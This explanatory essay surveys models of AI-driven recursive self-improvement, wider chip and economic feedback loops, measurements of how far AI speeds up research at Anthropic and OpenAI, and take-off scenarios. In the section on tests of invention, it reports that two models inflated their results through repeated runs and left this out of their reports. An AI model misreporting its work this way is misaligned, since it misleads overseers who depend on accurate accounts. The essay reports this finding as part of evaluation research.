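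A spreadsheet model in the same research note gives much longer delays. It starts when AI has just taken over all AI research and software is doubling every two to six weeks. The table shows how many months pass before ability goes to infinity in the model.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run took 30 days | Retraining, first run took 100 days |
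|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The 20% estimate assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short when AI takes over. The spreadsheet assumes that full automation arrives while runs are still long. Epoch AI's finding that runs have been getting longer makes the larger delays more relevant, at least if automation comes soon. Part of the delay comes from the computing power used for retraining, which is half the total in the spreadsheet.

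However, the model doesn't resolve Ord's objection, because it assumes that retraining continuously improves the existing AI, so no improvement has to wait for a training run to finish. If a company could use each new AI only after a complete run, ability could reach infinity only if the length of the runs shrank towards zero quickly enough. Ord expects their length to reach a minimum first.

### Loops without retraining

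A company can improve an AI without retraining it by changing its instructions, its tools or how it runs on the chips. These cycles can take only hours. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about four hours for each round of changes to its harness, and AIDE² took about two hours for each rewrite of its research agent.

Such loops meet the speed condition in Ord's theorem but probably not the other condition, because their gains run out. Ord thinks an agent that can only redesign its own harness is very unlikely to improve without limit. The AIDE² results fit this view, since the team could not show that the improved agent was better than the human-built one at producing further improvements.

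Fast loops can still speed up the slow ones. An agent with a better harness may design the next training run sooner, and the harness loop then builds on the new model.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the loop with a built-in delay between a gain in AI ability and its effect on research. The central quantity is a reproduction number, like the average number of people that each person with a disease infects:

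R = χ × a ÷ σ

In the formula R = χa/σ, a is how strongly better AI could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that effect that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI that is 1% more capable could raise research productivity by 3%, half of this effect remains, and the same advance makes further progress 1% harder. Then R is 0.5 × 3 ÷ 1, or 1.5.

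A small extra advance leads to larger ones later if R is above 1, but its effect fades if R is below 1. This threshold is similar to the condition that r is above 1, but it also applies while people still do part of the research.

The delay limits how fast gains can multiply, though it does not affect whether R is above 1. The effect of a small extra advance can grow at most R-fold in each delay. If R is 1.5, the limit is 2.25-fold a year with a six-month delay and about fivefold with a three-month delay. Hiring more people or buying more chips can bring growth closer to this limit, but cannot raise it unless they also raise R or shorten the delay.

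Fast progress is poor evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A company can advance quickly with R below 1 by spending more, and a loop with R slightly above 1 may at first be too slow to notice.

Burtsev simulates several strengths of feedback, all with a six-month delay. The simulations start in 2026 and measure how many years AI takes to become broadly competent, and how many more it takes to become far more capable. The peak values of R below follow from the formula.

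| Highest value of R | Years until broadly competent AI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 72 |
| 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Even feedback with R well below 1 saves more than 20 years in total. In the fastest case, the final stage takes less time than the delay before a new AI affects research. Superintelligence therefore arrives before the first broadly competent AI can contribute to it, and the speed of the final stage depends on earlier, weaker systems.

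These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The 24-year starting point comes from expert surveys. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback, the growing difficulty of research, and the thresholds for broad competence and superintelligence without estimating them from data. The six-month delay is a plausible guess. The model also assumes a ceiling on what the current approach to AI can achieve, so R always falls below 1 eventually. A new approach could raise the ceiling and start another period of amplification.

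The loop can also run through several companies. Suppose an advance at either of two companies leads to 0.6 times as much further progress at the same company and 0.5 times as much at the other. Neither company has an R above 1 by itself, but together they have an R of 1.1. How quickly they benefit depends on how fast ideas pass between them. Burtsev assumes a delay of about four months for companies that rely mostly on their own research and a year for rival blocs that have to copy and adapt each other's advances.

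## Wider loops through chips, factories and the economy

An AI company's chips come from other firms, which need factories, energy and customers' money. If AI could do more of the work in those industries, the loop would supply some of the computing power it otherwise lacks. In a 2025 report on types of intelligence explosion, Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops, which they expect AI to automate in the order below.

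### Software, chip technology and chip production

In the software loop, AI takes over the work of AI researchers. The main delay is training a new model, which the report estimates takes about three months.

In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which makes the machines that print their circuits. The same number of factories can then produce better chips. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but it might take a year to print as many chips as already exist. A better printing machine takes longer to have an effect, because someone has to build and install it first.

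In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them. The result is more chips, but a new factory takes years to build.

The table gives the report's estimates, which the three researchers call very rough. The percentages are the chances that progress would accelerate once AI did all the work, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation or war.

| Loop | Main delay | Accelerates by itself | Accelerates together with the loops above it | Possible growth before physical limits |
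|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months | 50% | – | Trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months | 65% | 75% | Millionfold |
| Chip production | Years | 80% | 90% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The slowest loop, in which robots build more robots and factories, is the most likely to accelerate because it depends least on new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which is enough for steady exponential growth. Any improvement in the robots then makes growth accelerate, unless extracting materials gets harder at a faster rate than technology improves. This reasoning is plausible, but it concerns robots that can do every job in mining and construction. Nobody has built such robots, so there are no measurements of their past returns, whereas researchers have some for software.

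### How far away the physical limits are

The last column measures growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. For software, Davidson and colleagues suppose that training the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ calculations. A human brain does about 10²⁴ while it learns, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a 100,000-fold improvement. They guess that software could then improve another ten-million-fold. If training the first such AI took only 10²⁷ calculations, the total room for improvement would be a hundredth as large.

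Chips of the current kind could improve about a hundredfold. The full millionfold gain would bring chips close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might allow further gains.

Chip production could grow a billionfold beyond the figure in the table if people captured all the Sun's energy, since only about one two-billionth of it reaches Earth.

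Effective compute could grow by a factor of 10²³, the product of the three figures in the table. In recent years, a thousandfold increase has brought an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that continued, software would allow four more such advances, chip technology two, and chip production on Earth nearly two.

Distant limits leave time for progress to accelerate, but fast progress could reach them quickly. Davidson and colleagues think it conceivable that effective compute will eventually double every day, compared with about every three months recently. At that pace, the trillionfold improvement in software would take 40 days. As evidence that chip production could be this fast, they point out that fruit flies, and so their brains, can double in number in days. The analogy is weak because, as they acknowledge, a fly's brain cannot run whatever software someone gives it.

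### The money loop

One of the wider loops already operates without robots. Better models earn revenue, which buys computing power to build even better ones. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion between July and September 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's revenue for the same months was $10 billion, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

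Much of this money goes back into computing. The research firm Sacra estimates Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.9 billion for the quarter, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents the quarter before. Only part of this spending helps to build new models, because the company also needs chips to serve its customers.

The loop does not yet pay for itself. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI's was $10.9 billion, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), so it spent more than two dollars for each dollar it earned. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

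Larger companies provide much of the remaining money. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made capital investments of over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Analysts at TrendForce expect nine large cloud companies to invest $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Not all of this is for AI, but it far exceeds what Anthropic and OpenAI earn. The growth of computing power therefore still depends heavily on investors and on profits from older businesses.

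In spring 2026 it looked as if the money loop might be speeding up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Todd asked whether the faster pace would last. In the third quarter, Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue grew by about 48%, or 4.7-fold a year, the same rate as in 2025. These figures show very fast growth but no acceleration, though the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently and one quarter is too short to establish a trend.

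Money also buys less computing power when chips are scarce. Todd reports that the price of computing had been falling by about 30% a year, then rose by 30% in four months. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing. Until manufacturers make more or better chips, some of the extra revenue only raises the price of existing chips.

### When the loops combine

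*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines technological and economic feedback in one model. Progress in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. For example, faster chips help software researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

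Two sectors can achieve this together even when neither could alone. Suppose, using numbers that are not from the paper, that AI does all software research, where the returns to research, r, are 0.8. Software progress alone would then slow down. Suppose AI also does 5% of chip research, where r is 5, roughly the historical figure for computing hardware.

If the AI workforce grows by 1%, software eventually becomes 0.8% more efficient. Total effort in chip research rises by only 0.05%, but with an r of 5, chips become 0.25% better. More efficient software and better chips both allow more AI workers to run, so the workforce grows by a further 1.05%. That increase leads to a slightly larger one, and so on.

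With more sectors, economists put these effects in a matrix, a square table showing how much a gain in each technology eventually adds to every other. The matrix in the example has four entries.

| | After a 1% gain in software | After a 1% gain in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Further gain in software | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Further gain in chips | 0.25% | 0.25% |

Starting with gains of 0.8% in software and 0.25% in chips, the next round brings 0.84% and 0.2625%. Both are 1.05 times as large as before. This common factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and growth is explosive if it is above 1:

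matrix × gains = eigenvalue × gains

With software alone, the matrix has a single entry, r, which must again exceed 1. The money loop raises the eigenvalue. If a 1% larger AI workforce raised output enough to buy 0.1% more chips, the eigenvalue would be 1.15.

### A singularity within six years?

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When they assumed full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors, the simulation produced a singularity, or infinite growth in finite time, within six years.

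The small share of automation outside software can make growth explosive only if software is already near the threshold. In the example without the money loop, the eigenvalue falls from 1.05 to 0.95 if AI does 3% of chip research instead of 5%, or if r for software is 0.7 instead of 0.8. If r for software were 1.2, growth would be explosive even without any contribution from chips.

The date is even more sensitive to the assumptions than the outcome is. In the equation for software alone, with a duplication exponent of 0.6 and a first doubling of efficiency that takes four months, efficiency becomes infinite after about five years if r is 1.2 and about 17 years if r is 1.05. A date within six years therefore requires feedback well above the threshold or very fast progress at the start.

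Delays also matter, because six years is enough time for many training runs but very few generations of chip factories. If each cycle of improvement takes at least some fixed minimum time, Ord's theorem rules out a true singularity, although growth could still be enormous.

The example also assumes that AI workers stay equally useful as their numbers grow. If people still do 95% of chip research and AI cannot replace them, a millionfold larger AI workforce will soon have nothing useful to add. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that their result still holds with such bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

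### Tasks that resist automation

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) explains why the remaining tasks matter so much, building on an observation by the economist William Baumol. Farming became far more productive, but food became cheap, so farming's share of the economy shrank. Spending moved towards work that was harder to improve. The essential tasks that improve most slowly can therefore hold back the whole economy.

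In an extreme version, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, and machines do their tasks instantly and at no cost. As with research that needs human judgement, output can rise at most tenfold while people still do 10% of the tasks. If machines take over 5% of the tasks people still do each year, output grows by about 5% a year. Growth accelerates only if the human share of tasks shrinks by a larger percentage each year, or if machines take over every task.

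Aghion and colleagues show the same pattern in a less extreme model. When machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth settles at a steady rate. In one simulation, workers still receive about two-thirds of all income when almost all tasks are automated, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

Their theory also allows explosive growth if machines do all research and new ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. It can happen even with partial automation, if extra work on some tasks can make up well enough for too little work on others. One step in their original proof of this was wrong, but Phil Trammell later supplied a correct one.

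The 2017 and 2026 papers are closer than their headline results suggest. In both, slow-moving tasks can restrain growth, and the outcome depends on how fast those tasks disappear. Neither paper establishes that speed. Aghion and colleagues wrote that economists did not know enough about automation to choose the right assumptions, and a simulation calibrated to progress in AI cannot show how fast robots will learn to build factories.

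Some bottlenecks would remain even if AI did every task. Computers became about a hundred billion times as fast after the Second World War, while power plants made only modest gains in efficiency. Carnot's theorem limits how much of its heat a power plant can turn into useful work, no matter who designs the plant.

Fast invention could also weaken the incentive to invent. Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which each innovation replaces the previous one and requires a step by machines, then a step by people. If the machines become very fast, each new product is profitable for too short a time to pay for the human step, and innovation tapers off. This applies only while people are still needed and private profit pays for their work.

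### Measured growth so far

The wider loop has not yet visibly changed economic growth. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones thinks AI could well raise the long-standing American growth rate of about 2% a year, but he expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but their productivity has risen far less.

Steady growth so far is only weak evidence against a later acceleration, because AI companies are still small compared with the world economy. At their third-quarter rate, Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about $108 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of world output. If that grew 4.7-fold a year for two more years, it would reach about 2%, enough for a large effect on productivity to start showing in national statistics.

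Investment in AI could raise measured growth before the AI itself does. A new data centre adds to a country's output while people are building it, even if the AI it later runs makes nobody more productive. Evidence of the wider loop would have to be rising output per worker outside the AI industry, or chips and factories that become cheaper to make because AI does more of the work.

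## How far AI now speeds up AI research

AI's effect on its own development is easier to see inside AI companies than in economic statistics. A company can compare how fast its models improve now with how fast they improved when people did nearly all the work. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published some of the figures needed for this comparison, and Anthropic also let METR study confidential data.

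### Twice the pace at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models for the work.

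The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the scores, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change since then, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR settled on about 2 for well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

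Unreleased models also affect the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with progress continuing at the same rate afterward as before. The newer internal models make that interpretation much harder to defend, but outsiders cannot test them.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast overall and the 80% estimate is right, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

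A new training method could also have contributed. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, when AI was doing little AI research. Companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, at roughly the same time. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so it includes that faster pace, but another advance in training could have had a similar effect in late 2025.

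Readers cannot check how METR ruled this out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% is therefore an informed judgement that outsiders have to take largely on trust.

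Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

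A second METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), measures the time horizons of public models from several companies. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's mostly software-related tasks, the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. These test results do not show how much faster a company's research becomes when its staff use the models.

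### From twice the progress to ten times the work

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers themselves far more. The argument concerns uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply what a researcher gets done in a given time. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

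1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to provide the whole speed-up. Suppose each used to provide half the progress. Algorithms must then improve three times as fast, because the average of 1 and 3 is 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

2. Better algorithms take both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and combine as in the Cobb–Douglas function, so research output is the square root of labour times experiment compute. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, a two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms requires four to nine times as much labour.

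3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more labour than reaching it did. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about ten.

4. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close.

A tenfold uplift would be more useful than a team of ten, because the team's members would have to divide the work and keep one another informed. Cotra compares it to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else.

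The result is very sensitive to the starting figure because the second step squares it. The table repeats the first two steps for different estimates of the overall speed-up, assuming that algorithms previously provided half the progress.

| Overall speed-up | Basis | Speed-up in algorithms | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | All developers' models included | 1.8 | 3 |
| 1.7 | AI's share of the main estimate | 2.4 | 6 |
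| 2 | The pace doubles | 3 | 9 |
| 2.8 | Top of the 95% interval | 4.6 | 21 |

The even split in the first step is a guess. If algorithms used to provide two-thirds of the progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast instead of three times. The two sources may not even be separable, since some of the most valuable algorithms of the past decade only showed their full advantage in large training runs.

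The second step depends on how well labour can replace experiments. To triple research output with experiment compute on its old trend, a company needs nine times the labour if the elasticity of substitution is 1, about six times if it is 2, and about 12 times if it is 0.83. At 0.5, no amount of labour is enough. The step also assumes that experiment compute for Anthropic's researchers stayed on its old trend. If it had doubled relative to that trend, 4.5 times the labour would be enough instead of nine.

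Cotra's third adjustment, which raises an estimate of 4–9 to 10, may be far too small. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency normally triples each year and that r is 1. Six months at triple speed would bring a year and a half of normal progress, so efficiency would end up three times as high as on the old trend. With r at 1, research effort would have to triple again to keep up the pace, reaching nine times its old trend. If labour provided all of that increase, the uplift would have to be 81. Nobody reports anything close. Either ideas get harder to find more slowly than assumed, or something besides labour contributed, or progress sped up less than the index suggests.

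The fourth step offers little independent support, because researchers are poor judges of their own uplift. An uplift of ten also requires that the work AI does not speed up took less than a tenth of a researcher's time before AI. If METR is right about the cause, Cotra's general point holds, and uplift has to be well above two. The choice of ten over four or twenty rests mostly on assumptions.

### Why code and self-reports exaggerate

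Claude, Anthropic's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said that Claude's share was above 90% in September and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

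The two figures may count code slightly differently, but a jump from eightfold to 45-fold in one quarter shows that the amount of code written is only loosely related to progress. Nothing in METR's estimates rose nearly that fast. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

One reason is that people ask for more code when it takes them little effort. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, so Claude did not save the company four years of work.

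Thomas Kwa of METR nevertheless argued in July 2026 that eight times as much code implies an uplift above two, a conclusion that some colleagues dispute. A comment on Kwa's post illustrates the dispute with a case in which coding used to take half of a researcher's time and every project needs a fixed amount of code. Even instant coding could then only double the number of projects, and with it the amount of useful code. If the amount of code rises eightfold, either researchers have found ways to use code in place of other work, or much of the extra code is worth little.

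Self-reports have a similar problem. If AI does half of someone's job ten times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast, but the tenfold gain is easier to remember. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported was the median answer of 130 researchers in March 2026, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the exact question was and how long people had spent answering it.

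An earlier Anthropic survey had more basic faults. METR (2026) reviewed it in May and criticised the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

### Speed tests and the 26% estimate

Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make the program run as fast as possible without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast.

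This is better evidence than code volume, because every model gets the same task and a computer measures the result. But Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was. Engineers have already optimised the programs that train Anthropic's largest models, so those programs cannot be sped up 52-fold.

In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of its research work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Leading meant that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. To make the estimate, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work,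 and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

An obvious weakness is that Claude was used to rate Claude's work. The 26% also counts only work above a fixed threshold, so it can rise quickly when many tasks move from just below the threshold to just above it. It doesn't measure how much time anyone saves, either. If people still have to check everything Claude leads, Anthropic might gain little speed.

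### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company met this goal. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

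By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher worked. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked, according to 龙 in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, a Chinese report on the company's data. Both figures measure running time, so an agent that spends a day on a dead end counts as much as one that finds a useful result. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, nevertheless describes the agents as doing three days' work for each day of human work.

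The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. OpenAI cautions that agents don't account for all of the increase, because its computing power had also grown greatly. Agents produced far more text for writing code, launching training runs and finding faults than for deciding what to do or whether to continue. OpenAI doubts that overall progress will grow as fast as these measures.

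A second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, adds an index of model ability called the "OpenAI ECI", after the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index is more informative than counts of agents or experiments because it measures what the research achieves.

### Two tests of invention

Epoch AI tested whether models could come up with a new training method by themselves (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each a training method to improve and 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips. The benchmark was SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had access to the internet.

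On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Most of the method seems to have come from existing work. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones, although they wrote in their working notes that this would inflate the scores. Fable 5's report barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's left them out. A company using such results would have to check each one, which would take up some of the time that AI saves.

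Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper did better. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, but it still did not match the original. A lack of ideas is therefore not the models' only difficulty.

The test compares AI with one successful paper, but many human ideas fail. The 15% score shows that the models could not reproduce a good human result. Owen and Bye do not report how a typical researcher would do with the same 3,000 hours, so the models may have done no worse than most people would have.

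Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. One agent's work scored 2 out of 6 and the other's scored 1, both clear rejections.

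Both agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas closely resembled the original authors'. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, found no effect, and presented the null result as meaningful. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats to the papers. The agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

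The test covered only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared. Stronger models have come out since, so the test may already understate what AI can do.

### How fast engineering and weak invention fit together

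These failures are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, because AI can help researchers without inventing anything. Suppose 80% of a project's time goes into writing code, running experiments and fixing faults, and AI makes that part ten times as fast. If people do the remaining thinking at their old speed, the project takes 28% of its original time, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast. Faster engineering could make the project at most five times as fast, because the thinking would still take 20% of the original time.

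The two tests also left agents alone for days, while researchers at a company can step in after an hour. Human judgement is most valuable when an agent is about to make a mistake such as rejecting a good idea because of a poor dataset, which a researcher can prevent with one sentence of advice.

Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from many small improvements, with major inventions such as the Transformer arriving years apart. Claude is good at scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. The company's own experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one supports this. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and how to score it, and the method did not transfer cleanly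 to full-size models.

There is some evidence that AI models' judgement is also improving. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time with the best model of November 2025 and 64% with the best model of April 2026. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude could thus help a researcher whose approach isn't working, but would often make things worse if it were left to decide everything.

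Faster engineering could also speed up research only temporarily, while researchers work through a backlog of ideas they had no time to test. Once they have tested the best ones, the pace depends more on how quickly someone can think of new ideas.

### Telling a compounding loop from a single speed-up

Cotra warns that the trend points to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. One year at double speed is not enough to establish that it does. Suppose a company's models gained 10 index points a year until AI doubled the pace. The table uses invented figures to show three ways this could continue.

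| | Before | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives researchers a single boost | 10 | 20 | 14 | 11 |
| AI improves just fast enough to offset harder ideas | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Each gain speeds up the next | 10 | 20 | 30 | 45 |

The first row follows from Jones's equation. A single boost to research effort raises the pace, but researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, and the pace drifts back towards its old rate. In the second row, the uplift has to keep growing for the pace to stay level. The loop speeds up only in the third row. All three rows look the same at the end of the first year.

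Even a lasting rise in the pace of AI progress would not prove that the feedback loop compounds. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a sudden jump in ability and a trend two to three times as steep, but a better training method could explain both without any help from AI systems doing research. To prove compounding, a company would have to show that each generation of models speeds up the search for the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

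It could do this by randomly assigning research teams either the newest model or the previous one, with equal computing power for experiments. It would then compare how much the teams' discoveries cut the cost of training, and repeat the trial with each generation. If the newest model's advantage stayed the same or shrank while discoveries got harder, progress would eventually slow. In September, before METR published its assessment, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself.

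Repeating the tests of invention would help too. If new models began to match human-invented methods they had never seen, people would have to do less of the work, and the limit on the speed-up would rise. Owen and Bye plan to expand their test and run it again.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Some bottlenecks have already appeared. Anthropic's staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, and OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

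Growing computing power makes all of this harder to interpret, because it lets companies run more experiments while AI is also adding labour. A chip shortage could help separate the two effects. If a company's algorithms kept improving faster and faster while its computing power and staff barely grew, that would be the strongest evidence yet of self-sustaining acceleration.

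## Take-off scenarios and the time each leaves to respond

Take-off is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. The faster it happens, the less time people have to respond.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three speeds of take-off. A slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. During a slow take-off, governments could set up new institutions and train experts. During a moderate one, they would have to rely mostly on the laws and agencies they already had. A fast one might be over before most people noticed it, so only earlier preparations would help.

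In 2018 Paul Christiano defined a slow take-off as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this "slow" take-off includes growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year output takes more than twenty years to double. Christiano expected a slow take-off because somewhat weaker AI systems should come before extremely powerful ones, and should already be changing the economy by the time those arrive.

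The same take-off can be moderate by Bostrom's definition and fast by Christiano's. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in a year while the economy was still growing at 3% a year, output might double in one year before it had ever doubled in four years.

### One project or many

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky used Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, to debate whether a single AI project could overtake the rest of the world combined.

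Yudkowsky thought one AI project could pull far ahead of the others within weeks or even hours. He expected intelligence to depend on a small number of deep insights, so a team that found the last one might have an AI that could improve itself. His main precedent was human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain had enormous effects. He also doubted that AI projects would trade much, because a part of one system would be hard to fit into another with a different design.

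Hanson expected intelligent machines to need a great deal of knowledge, which many teams would gather piece by piece. Most innovations are small, and others soon buy or copy them. He therefore expected projects that shared parts to beat those that built everything themselves. AI could still bring extremely fast growth, as farming and industry did by the standards of their time, but the growth would be spread across much of the economy.

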